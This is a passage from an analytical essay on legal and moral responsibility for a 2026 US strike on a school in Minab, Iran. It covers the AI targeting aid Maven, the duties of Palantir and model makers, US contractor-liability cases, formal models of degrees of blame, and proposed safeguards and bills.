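Whether a state has knowingly assisted a partner can depend on whose knowledge counts as the state's. Suppose one ministry has learned that a partner regularly bombs civilians on purpose, while an intelligence agency that has not heard this sends the partner coordinates. If the state knows only what the officials sending the coordinates know, it has not knowingly assisted the bombing of civilians. Milanovic recognises that parts of a government may not exchange information, so that nobody properly assesses the risk of sharing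 intelligence, but he warns against exaggerating this difficulty.

Milanovic thinks a partner's past conduct is the best evidence of what it will do. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that a British minister had acted irrationally in licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia without trying to determine whether past Saudi strikes in Yemen had broken the law. Milanovic sees no reason in principle to treat sharing intelligence differently from supplying weapons. Sharing intelligence may even call for more caution, because a state cannot take back a target's location once its partner knows it.

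*The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (Milanovic, Schmitt and Goodman, 2025) addressed intelligence that other countries supplied for American attacks on boats. Those attacks were deliberate policy, so an ally of the United States could predict them. A strike like Minab is harder to predict, and one mistake does not establish a pattern. An ally can learn about a pattern only if somebody counts the mistakes. Central Command still classifies the report of civilian deaths in Mosul as "non-credible", although Dutch investigators have visited the site, interviewed witnesses and published their findings. An ally that judged the risk from American assessments alone would therefore miss those seven deaths.

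## What suppliers know and what they answer for

A company that supplies an AI targeting aid contributes to strikes from outside the chain of command, much as an ally does when it shares intelligence. The company usually knows how its software fails but little about the targets. The armed force knows the targets and the mission but often understands those failures only vaguely.

### What each side would need from the other

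To judge whether a strike recommendation deserves trust, somebody has to combine facts that the two sides hold separately.

| To find out | The supplier would have to provide | The military would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| How often the tool is wrong | Error rates in tests, by kind of target | How its real targets differ from the tested ones |
| Whether old records matter | Whether the tool reads and shows dates | The age of its records |
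| What an update has changed | Which parts changed and which tests the company repeated | Which operations depend on those parts |
| Whether users understand the tool | A list of what it does not check | What staff believe it checks |

Suppose a supplier tests its tool on records less than a year old and finds that 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong. The force that buys the tool knows that a third of its records are more than ten years old. Neither fact is alarming by itself, so both sides may think they have nothing to report. Together, the two facts mean that the 2 percent figure is nearly useless for targets in the older records.

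Secrecy makes this exchange harder, but it is a weaker excuse for Maven than for most systems, because Palantir had people with security clearances inside Central Command's headquarters. Palantir's people could have asked the command's staff what they thought Maven checked. Whether anyone did is not publicly known.

### Palantir's position after Minab

Palantir reasonably disclaims responsibility for the data in Maven, since it did not photograph the school or write the record that listed it as a military building. The company also told the Los Angeles Times that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

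Palantir's claim that it had no duty to spot deficiencies in the intelligence is harder to assess without the contract. Even if the contract imposed no such duty, the company may have known that users' understanding of a tool often differs from the contract's terms. If so, it could have foreseen that some staff would expect checks that Maven did not make. A contract clause that few of them had read would not have corrected that expectation, but an on-screen notice that Maven had not checked a record's age might have.

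American product law generally expects manufacturers to warn of dangers in foreseeable uses, though it sometimes lets them rely on an expert buyer to pass the warning on. An armed force is an expert buyer, but if its staff expect the software to warn them, this defence would leave the manufacturer and the armed force each relying on the other to give the warning.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, went further in October. According to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, he called Bloomberg's reporting that staff had relied too heavily on Maven "wrong" and said the likely cause was human error, but that people should wait for the final investigation. He has an obvious interest in a finding of human error. The two accounts are less opposed than he suggested, because relying on Maven for a check it did not make would be a human error.

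Sankar argued that AI makes safety checks and target verification more consistent. He also said that work which once took 50 people two weeks now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. Much of the old work may have been drudgery, but some of those people presumably looked at the images. The one person left needs to know which of the old checks the software now does and which are no longer done.

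### Whether a later fix shows that the check was possible

Since the strike, Palantir has added AI that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify the target. Sankar described this as double-checking work "outside the process that we own". The addition does not by itself show that the company was at fault for not doing this before February.

American federal courts do not allow that inference. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. One reason is that a company might hesitate to make its product safer if the improvement could be used against it in court. Another is that an improvement does not necessarily show earlier carelessness, since careful people also learn from accidents. In 1869 the English judge Baron Bramwell rejected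 the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

But the rule lets a court admit the improvement as evidence that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that it was. Feasibility matters most under the duty to verify. The rule also doesn't bind UN investigators or the Pentagon's own inquiry, which can give the improvement whatever weight it deserves.

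That weight depends on the check. Long before 2026, software could compare a record's date with the date of the newest image, so this check was almost certainly possible in February. Searching thousands of intelligence reports for contradictions probably requires a capable language model. Those models improved a great deal during the year, so a system that can do this in September is weaker evidence that it was possible in February. Palantir also needed access to the right data, because no added check could have found the analyst's 2019 remarks if Maven had no connection to the tool that contained them.

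The new checks may give Palantir more to answer for in future strikes, because staff now have reason to expect Maven to flag stale intelligence. American tort law can hold someone who takes on a safety check liable for doing it carelessly if other people relied on it.

### The makers of the models inside

The maker of a language model inside a targeting aid is usually further removed from strike decisions than the company that integrates the model. The maker may know from its own tests how often the model invents facts or misreads a document, but it may not see the classified documents that users feed into the model or know that an operation is under way.

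*Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, found that a chatbot like Claude, the Anthropic model then built into Maven, had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the target of the school strike. This fits the other evidence that the error came from an old record, though some early coverage gave Claude a large role in the strike.

A dispute about a different operation shows that a model maker may be expected to know little about how the military uses its models. According to Fortune (2026), Undersecretary of Defense Emil Michael alleged that Palantir had told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether its models had been used in the mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic rejected this account, saying it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with industry partners, apart from routine technical conversations.

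Whichever account is right, both sides treated such a question as one a model maker should not ordinarily ask. There are sound reasons to keep companies out of operational decisions. But if a model contributes to a misidentification and nobody tells its maker, the people best able to find the cause will not know to look for it.

Anthropic and the Pentagon also fought over the company's insistence that its contract limit use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither limit would stop the military from using a model to recommend targets that a person then approves, so the dispute had little to do with systems like Maven. A contract term for targeting aids might have required the customer to report misidentifications or to test each new version of the model on old records.

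By October, Sankar was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The work may well have continued without interruption, but a different model makes different mistakes, so tests of the old model and users' experience with it are a poor guide to the new one.

A supplier that dislikes how a customer uses its product can refuse to supply it, but this has limited effect if another company will supply it instead. CSIS notes that Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and that Palantir took its place shortly afterwards.

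### Weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, but the review is a good time to demand a supplier's test results. The United States is not bound by Article 36, though the Pentagon has long required legal reviews of weapons as a matter of policy.

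It is unsettled whether the article covers software that only advises. One argument against coverage is that a program that ranks buildings injures nobody by itself, and if every decision aid needed a weapons review, maps and spreadsheets would need one too. But the article also covers methods of warfare, and a force that finds its targets in a new way has arguably adopted a new method. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Software used that way is much closer to a method of warfare than a map is.

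A sensible criterion for requiring an Article 36 review would be whether the software substantially influences what the force attacks. A tool that nominates or ranks targets would then need a review, but one that only displays a map would not. The duty to take precautions can require similar testing even if Article 36 does not apply, so whether it applies matters less.

A review of Maven could not have found the error in the Minab school's record, because reviewers examine the system and not every fact that people will enter into it. They could have asked how Maven handles a ten-year-old record. But reviews go out of date when the supplier changes the software, and states rarely publish them, so victims may never learn what the supplier disclosed.

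### Suing a contractor in the United States

The families of the Minab victims have almost no chance of winning a negligence suit against the American government, but a supplier does not automatically share the government's protection.

Its main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective: it opened outward, so water pressure held it shut. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

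1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The judges added the duty to warn because a manufacturer would otherwise have a reason to hide a risk. Disclosing it might lose the contract, while hiding it would not expose the manufacturer to liability. Under *Boyle*, a supplier can therefore lose its defence by withholding a risk it knows about.

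Applying the test to Maven would require facts that are not public. If the Pentagon considered an alert for old records and approved a design without one, Palantir would have a good defence. If the Pentagon bought a standard product and never considered such an alert, the defence would probably fail at the first condition. If the procurement office knew that Maven did not check dates but Central Command's staff were unaware of this, a court applying the duty to warn would also have to decide whether "the government" knew.

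In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* limited how far contractors can extend this protection. The case concerned a Taliban operative who worked for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and built a suicide bomb there in 2016. The explosion killed five people and badly injured Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army had cleared the operative for employment, but its investigators held Fluor primarily responsible because the company had not supervised him as its contract required.

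A lower court had blocked Hencely's suit because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. A contractor has a defence only if its conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own, and the military had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's poor supervision. The ruling lets Hencely continue his suit but does not decide whether Fluor must pay.

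After *Hencely*, a claim that Palantir should have chosen a different target would almost certainly fail, because the military chooses the targets. A claim that Palantir carelessly failed to tell users what Maven did not check is more likely to succeed. The judges used an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity and leaves the rest to the manufacturer. A state can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature the contract does not mention.

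The families would still face serious obstacles. They would have to show that Palantir owed a duty to people near a target in Iran, and that its silence caused the deaths even though several officers could have stopped the strike. Palantir would probably blame the military, and much of the evidence on both sides would be classified. The three dissenting judges in *Hencely* worried about this kind of case, in which a company defends itself by questioning commanders and demanding sensitive documents.

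Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expects suppliers to respond to the ruling by rethinking their prices and the risks they accept. Congress could change the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) lists options that range from protecting contractors even when they breach their contracts to removing the combat defence altogether. A middle option would protect only contractors that followed specific government commands.

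Two months after *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court largely closed another route for suing suppliers in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped China identify and arrest them for their religious beliefs. The Court held that federal courts cannot create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, an old law that foreigners had used to bring human rights claims, according to *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Strike victims who want to sue a supplier in the United States are therefore mostly left with ordinary claims such as negligence.

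### Helping to commit a war crime

A supplier's employees could be criminally liable if they knowingly helped someone commit a war crime. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to apply this liability more often. They propose treating AI targeting aids as "digital co-perpetrators" as well as "digital subordinates". Programmers, procurement officers and commanders who knowingly contributed to a system with known or reasonably foreseeable risks could then be guilty as accessories to the resulting crimes.

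Scharf and Bazzy's main precedent is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted him as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro because he had supplied the attackers with weapons and support, though he had not carried out the killings himself. Scharf and Bazzy argue that software can likewise make an attack possible. They also note that the teams who write such software often know only part of its design and cannot predict everything it will do. A prosecutor would need to prove a knowing contribution, but would not need to trace exactly how the system produced a recommendation.

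The comparison with Katanga fails because of what an accessory must know. Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Contributors who do not share the group's aim must at least act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". Katanga helped fighters who meant to attack civilians. Officers who believe they are bombing a barracks have no such intention, so a supplier cannot know of one. A supplier may know that its tool makes mistakes without knowing that its users plan a crime, and a "reasonably foreseeable" test is closer to negligence than to the knowledge the article requires.

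Accessory liability fits a supplier that learns its customer is deliberately attacking civilians but keeps the software running. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced to death two executives of a company that had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. The main question at trial was whether they knew that the SS was using the gas to kill people. The court acquitted the company's technician because there was no evidence that he could influence the deliveries. A software engineer who cannot cancel a contract might have a similar defence.

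As long as prosecutors have to prove knowledge, accessory liability could encourage companies to stay ignorant of how their systems work, though Scharf and Bazzy think it would remove that incentive. A company that collects reports of misidentified buildings can improve its software, but it also creates evidence of what its managers knew. A competitor that never asks how customers use its product faces less legal risk, unless a prosecutor can show that its managers already suspected crimes and avoided confirming them.

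## Dividing responsibility among parties who knew different things

A supplier's engineer, an analyst and a general can all contribute to a wrongful strike without any of them committing a crime. People will still want to know how much blame each deserves. Philosophers were arguing about this question well before armies used AI, and computer scientists have since tried to calculate each person's share.

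### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to examine what each official had contributed and what excuse they had. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top because that ignores what subordinates did, and he rejected blaming the whole organisation because that tends to leave no individual answerable.

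*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work together, points out that a chain of command eases the problem because it determines who bears ultimate responsibility. This gives armies an advantage, but a chain of command helps only with the people in it. The DIA, which kept the Minab record, and Central Command, which used it, have no common superior below the top of the Pentagon, where nobody could be expected to know about a single building.

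Everyone involved can also sincerely feel blameless. In a passage Bo quotes, Hathaway and Khan explain that the officer who prepares a target may feel that the commander pushed him into an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander may believe he acted on good information. Both can blame the deaths on flawed intelligence.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a further difficulty, which he called the responsibility gap. Normally a manufacturer answers for how a machine works and an operator for how they use it. If the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, neither may be able to predict it, so blaming either seems unfair. Minab is a poor example of this gap and a much better one of the problem of many hands, because Maven apparently ranked the building under a label that people had given it.

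People often deal with such cases by blaming whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her research on aviation showed that control over flights had shifted toward automated systems while pilots still took the blame for accidents. In a targeting staff, the crumple zone might be a junior officer who accepted a strike recommendation. It might even be the analyst who left the remarks in 2019, although punishing one of the few people known to have noticed the changes would teach others not to write anything down.

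Some philosophers think the responsibility gap is an illusion. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that either nobody deserves blame for what a machine did, so there is no gap to fill, or somebody deserves it indirectly, for building or approving a machine that was too risky. West similarly argues that existing legal doctrines are enough. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument is fairly convincing about machines, but it does less to solve the problem of many hands, because someone still has to divide the indirect blame among the people who built, approved and used the system.

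Whether a responsibility gap exists also depends on how one defines responsibility. In an example from *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and either load is enough to do the damage. Suppose a factory is responsible only if it could have prevented the damage whatever the other did. If the two decide at the same time, neither is ever responsible, not even a factory that dumps its load alone, which seems strange. On the same definition, an analyst who cannot be sure that anyone will listen is never responsible for keeping quiet. This suggests that the definition is too demanding.

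### Responsibility and blame as numbers

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines both terms by degree. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for him was decisive, so N is 0 and each of his voters has a responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to vote differently before any one vote was decisive, so N is 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. An act that did not contribute to the outcome has a responsibility of 0.

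Responsibility in this sense depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knew them, while blame depends on what the person believed before acting. A person's degree of blame is the average of his degrees of responsibility in the situations he thought possible, weighted by how likely he thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

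The same method works for a strike. In an invented example, a building on a target list has become a clinic. An analyst thinks it 70 percent likely that the building is civilian, but he says nothing because he thinks a warning has only a 30 percent chance of being heeded. The commander, who can call off the strike, thinks it 1 percent likely that the building is civilian and approves the strike. If the commander would have listened to a warning, either of them could have saved the clinic, so each has a responsibility of 1. These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a fixed total.

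The analyst's silence matters only if the building is civilian and the commander would have listened. If those two things are independent, the analyst's degree of blame is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The commander, who ordered the strike, has a degree of blame of 0.01 × 1, or 0.01, so the analyst is 21 times as much to blame.

That may be fair if the commander's ignorance was innocent. If it was not, one can assess his blame using what he should have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given his actual beliefs, his blame for a patient's death is 0. But a lawyer might argue that he should have known about the danger and measured the patient's blood pressure, and on that basis his blame is high.

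The commander's blame depends in the same way on which duty he neglected. The second row of the table assumes that his file was seven years old and that 2 percent of military buildings pass into civilian use each year.

| What the commander believed, or should have | Chance that the building is civilian | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| What he actually believed | 1% | 0.01 |
| What he would have believed had he allowed for the file's age | 13% | 0.13 |
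| What he would have believed had he ordered a fresh image | 90% | 0.90 |

Lawyers have to decide which row to use by working out what he had a duty to check, because the definitions do not settle it. This raises the dispute about available information again in a different form.

### What the method leaves to judgement

The analyst's blame also depends on which model someone chooses. The figure of 0.21 comes from treating the commander's willingness to listen as fixed. If the model instead allows that willingness to vary, the analyst's silence has a responsibility of 1/2 even when the commander would have ignored the warning, because only one other thing would have had to change before the silence mattered. The analyst's blame then rises to 0.7 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.455. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their results can depend on such choices.

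Approval rules also affect responsibility scores. If three reviewers must all approve a target, each approval is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If only two approvals are needed and all three reviewers approve, each approval has a responsibility of 1/2. A force could therefore lower everyone's score by adding reviewers whose approval it does not need. Under American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility often does not shrink because there was another, and a victim may be able to recover the whole loss from whichever of them can pay. That rule is better suited to compensating a family than to deciding how severely to punish each officer.

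Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, which is a serious omission for military decisions. Sending a warning may take an analyst ten minutes, while cancelling a strike may leave a missile launcher free to fire. Two people with the same degree of blame can therefore deserve very different treatment.

The method can also make a large risk look small when applied to a single building. If a manager forwards 300 targets from old records, and 2 percent of them are wrong, his blame is only 0.02 for each building he could have held back. Over the whole list, his blame adds up to 6, the number of civilian buildings he should expect to be hit.

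Later researchers have adapted these ideas to people who act in turn and each see only part of the situation. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, add a description of the information each person acts on. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who has watched him puts poison in the wine. Under an influential earlier definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But in that case the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome and did not cause it.

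An analyst whose commander would have gone ahead even if warned is in much the same position as the bodyguard. Their approach therefore supports the lower figure of 0.21 for the analyst's silence.

Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, an assassin who poisons a drink has a responsibility of 1 if that was his only plan, but 1/2 if he would have tried again after holding back the first time. Triantafyllou and colleagues also correct this, giving him 1 in both cases. By the same reasoning, a headquarters could not reduce its responsibility for skipping one check by showing that it would have mishandled the next one too. In simulated card games, the largest total change that such corrections made to the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method.

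Exact degrees of responsibility quickly become impractical to calculate as a case grows, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) proposes an approximation. For a real strike, missing facts are a bigger obstacle than computation. Investigators would need to know what each person believed and what they would have done with different information. The public does not even know who approved the target at Minab.

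*BLADE* (2026) describes a looser method that may be more useful. Its software investigates why a group of AI agents failed at a task by tracing which earlier messages a decision depended on and auditing how the agents used them. It then picks out one responsible agent and one decisive error. Auditing each handoff would suit an inquiry into Minab, because the 2019 remarks were lost in one. But looking for a single decisive error would not suit it, because officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg (in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times) that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions.

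How an organisation divides blame also affects what people do before a strike. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh the responsibility they might incur against the rewards they expect. Officers do something similar, so a rule that excuses them for what they did not know will probably lead them to find out less. This is a good reason to judge proposed rules by both what they would have changed before the strike and whom they would have punished after it.

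### Passing on doubts and dating records

The most direct remedy for the lost remarks is a duty to pass on contrary information. An analyst who finds evidence against a target record would have to send it to the office that maintains the record, and that office would have to answer by a deadline. The duty to answer matters more. In 2019 the analyst wrote something down and apparently told a colleague, so a duty only to report might have changed nothing. If the DIA had had to reply, somebody would probably have looked at a recent image, and the school could have come off the target list years before the war.

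A duty to answer warnings also makes the analyst's silence harder to excuse. If the duty raises the chance that someone heeds his warning from 30 to 90 percent, his blame for saying nothing rises from 0.21 to 0.63. This seems right, since people have a decent excuse for staying silent when an office ignores every warning.

The main drawback of a duty to report is the number of reports it would produce. Analysts who fear punishment will report every new shed, and an office with thousands of reports and a deadline will dismiss most of them unread. Limiting the duty to evidence that could change a building's legal status would help. Secrecy is a smaller problem, because the analyst needs to know only which record is wrong, not whether anyone plans to strike the building.

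An expiry date on each record would have worked even if no analyst had noticed anything. Under the DIA's reported schedule for revalidating targets, a target stayed listed even after a missed deadline. With an expiry date, the military label would lapse, and staff could not put the building on a strike list until someone had checked it again. The imagery for Minab was about seven years old, so a five-year limit would already have passed.

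A record's expiry date should be counted from the newest evidence, not the last review, because in the Minab case staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. Even then, someone has to interpret the new image properly. According to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the imagery that targeting staff used did not show the school, although commercial images from 2018 show a football field and assembly areas. Either the official images were older than people have said, or nobody recognised what was in them. An expiry date helps much more with outdated images than with a failure to recognise what they show.

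The requirement also does little if commanders can waive it easily. There are good reasons to let them waive it in emergencies, but if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already bypassed warnings about old Iranian records. A waiver for a whole target list would have left the school on it. If a commander had to waive the requirement for each building separately and write down a reason, ordering a new image might have been easier.

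Renewing records is slow, as the update of North Korean targets showed, so suddenly requiring renewal would make much of the database unusable. A force could begin with fixed buildings near homes, schools and hospitals, where an old label is most dangerous.

Origin labels, which give the source and date of each fact, might have shown staff at Minab that the building's military status and its absence from the no-strike list came from the same neglected record. Intelligence agencies would object that labels can expose secret sources, but giving only the source type and date would avoid most of that risk and still show that the two facts had a common origin.

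### Logs and named verifiers

A log of what each person saw would probably not have saved the school, but it would have made the inquiry much easier. It could show who opened a warning, what Maven displayed about the age of the data, and whether anyone asked for a newer image. Investigators need those facts to distinguish an officer who never saw a risk from one who saw it and went ahead. In the invented case, they would use those facts to choose between 0.01 and a much higher figure.

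If a log records which files an officer opens, a cautious officer may leave a file closed to avoid creating evidence against himself. The log should therefore also record the files the system offered him that he did not open. Logs also do little for victims if the government keeps them secret or loses them, as the Dutch military appeared to have done with its video of Hawija. A court could assume that a missing log would have counted against the state, which is close to how the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission treated the missing evidence from Eritrea's pilots.

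A rule requiring a named verifier would have had a better chance of preventing the strike. Under the rule, one person signs for each target, stating that the building is still what the record says and giving the date of the evidence. Signing that statement for a particular building when the newest image is seven years old is harder than approving a list on the assumption that someone else has checked it.

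But this rule could create a moral crumple zone. If 21 analysts verified 1,000 targets in one shift, each would sign for about 48, and signing could become a reflex. Their superiors could then easily blame them for a pace the superiors had set. Other reviewers might check less carefully because the verifier's name was on the form. The rule is fair only if verifiers have recent images, enough time, and the power to hold back a target until they are satisfied. A commander who overrules a verifier should have to sign as well.

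### A pause after grave harm

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes a rule for targeting similar to the "error budget" that software companies sometimes use. If a service fails more often than they have agreed to tolerate, these companies stop releasing new versions until they have understood and fixed the problem. Under Hudson's proposal, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's part in the strike.

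A pause could not have saved the children in Minab, but it might have saved other people. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. According to Hudson, Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran, only about 1,000 of which came in the first day. The check that Palantir later added to Maven has reportedly caught some anomalies, so the school's record was probably not the only bad one.

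The Pentagon did nearly the opposite. It delayed its usual intelligence review of the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In March, during the investigation, it also made Maven a formal programme of record, a status meant to secure the system's funding and extend its use.

The strongest objection to an automatic pause is that an enemy could exploit it. If a government knows that a child's death will stop its opponent's targeting system, it has a reason to invent casualties or to put civilians where bombs will fall. Requiring credible evidence reduces this risk, but checking evidence takes time, and the pause is most useful in the first days. In a large campaign, the system would also be suspended constantly if every serious mistake triggered a pause.

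Suspending Maven might not have addressed the cause, because staff working without it would have used the same database, only more slowly. A narrower pause makes more sense. After Minab, Central Command could have stopped striking fixed buildings whose records were based on old images and continued its other strikes, with little military disadvantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross has made a similarly flexible recommendation that forces re-test or suspend an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

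### Compensation without fault

The families in Minab could be compensated without anyone first working out who knew what. In *War Torts* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that the law of war has a built-in accountability gap, because nobody has to pay for lawful, unintended civilian harm. She proposes that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not they broke the law.

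Such a rule would give a state a financial reason to find its own errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it had to pay $1 million for each civilian killed, that 2 percent of 300 old target records were wrong, and that each mistaken strike killed ten people. The state could expect to pay $60 million. Checking all 300 targets at ten minutes each would take analysts 50 hours. The state could see that the check was worth doing without first deciding whose job it was.

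One objection is that rich states could treat the payments as a price for killing civilians. This is a fair worry, but at present they often pay nothing. Another is that a government that can settle quickly has less reason to explain what happened, and many families want an explanation more than money. The government would therefore have to publish its findings as well as pay. States would also object to paying for lawful attacks, especially when the enemy had endangered civilians by placing a military base beside a school.

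States have accepted liability without fault elsewhere. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground. But falling satellites are rare and give nobody a military advantage, so states gave up much less by agreeing to that treaty than they would by accepting Crootof's proposal.

### What governments have adopted

As of early December 2026, no state is known to have adopted any of these rules in full. The United States has passed some related measures in its National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a Pentagon working group meant to make data easier to share. The law also requires intelligence agencies to track the performance of their AI and document its limitations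 and the origin of its data, a provision that the advocacy group ARI praised in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. This provision covers AI systems but not the target records that people feed into them.

The most relevant American bill is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June. It covers AI that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before the military could use such a system, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests, that staff had documented its known failure modes, and that it kept logs good enough for an investigation.

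| Proposed rule | Nearest measure in force | Nearest official proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pass on contrary information | Pentagon working group on sharing data | Extra human review of uncertain AI outputs, in Gillibrand's bill |
| Expiry dates and origin labels | DIA's reported schedule for revalidating targets; documentation of intelligence agencies' AI | Documentation of an AI system's limitations, in Gillibrand's bill |
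| Logs of what each person saw | Non-binding declaration that defence staff should be able to audit military AI | Logs and record-keeping, in Gillibrand's bill |
| One named verifier | Codes that control who may edit target records | Naming the accountable decision-makers for each type of AI system, in Gillibrand's bill |
| Pause after grave harm | Duty to cancel an attack once its target is clearly unlawful | Red Cross advice on suspending unreliable systems |
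| Compensation without fault | Voluntary payments | None from a government |

Gillibrand's bill would have done more to help investigate the strike on the school at Minab than to prevent it. Its logs might have shown what staff saw, but the bill would name people accountable for a whole type of system rather than require someone to sign for each building. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes stolen AI models, tampered data and deceptive behaviour by a model. It does not list mistaken strikes, though the defence secretary could add them.

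Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes five other Senate bills that take different approaches. One, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would require evidence that AI used in applying force makes no more errors than trained human operators. That is a sensible minimum for a program that identifies tanks, but software could meet it at Minab while missing the school, because human reviewers had missed the school for years. Just Security also notes that the bills do not specify how much time and information people need for their review to be a real safeguard.

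Parts of these proposals may still become law through the annual defence bill. The House version would extend the Pentagon's AI policy, which has focused on autonomous weapons, to software that supports planning and targeting (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). On 10 June a Senate committee approved rules that stress human judgement and responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

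The House passed its bill in July. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill that month in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In early December the two parties were still negotiating a final text, and Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that party leaders might attach it to a government funding bill.
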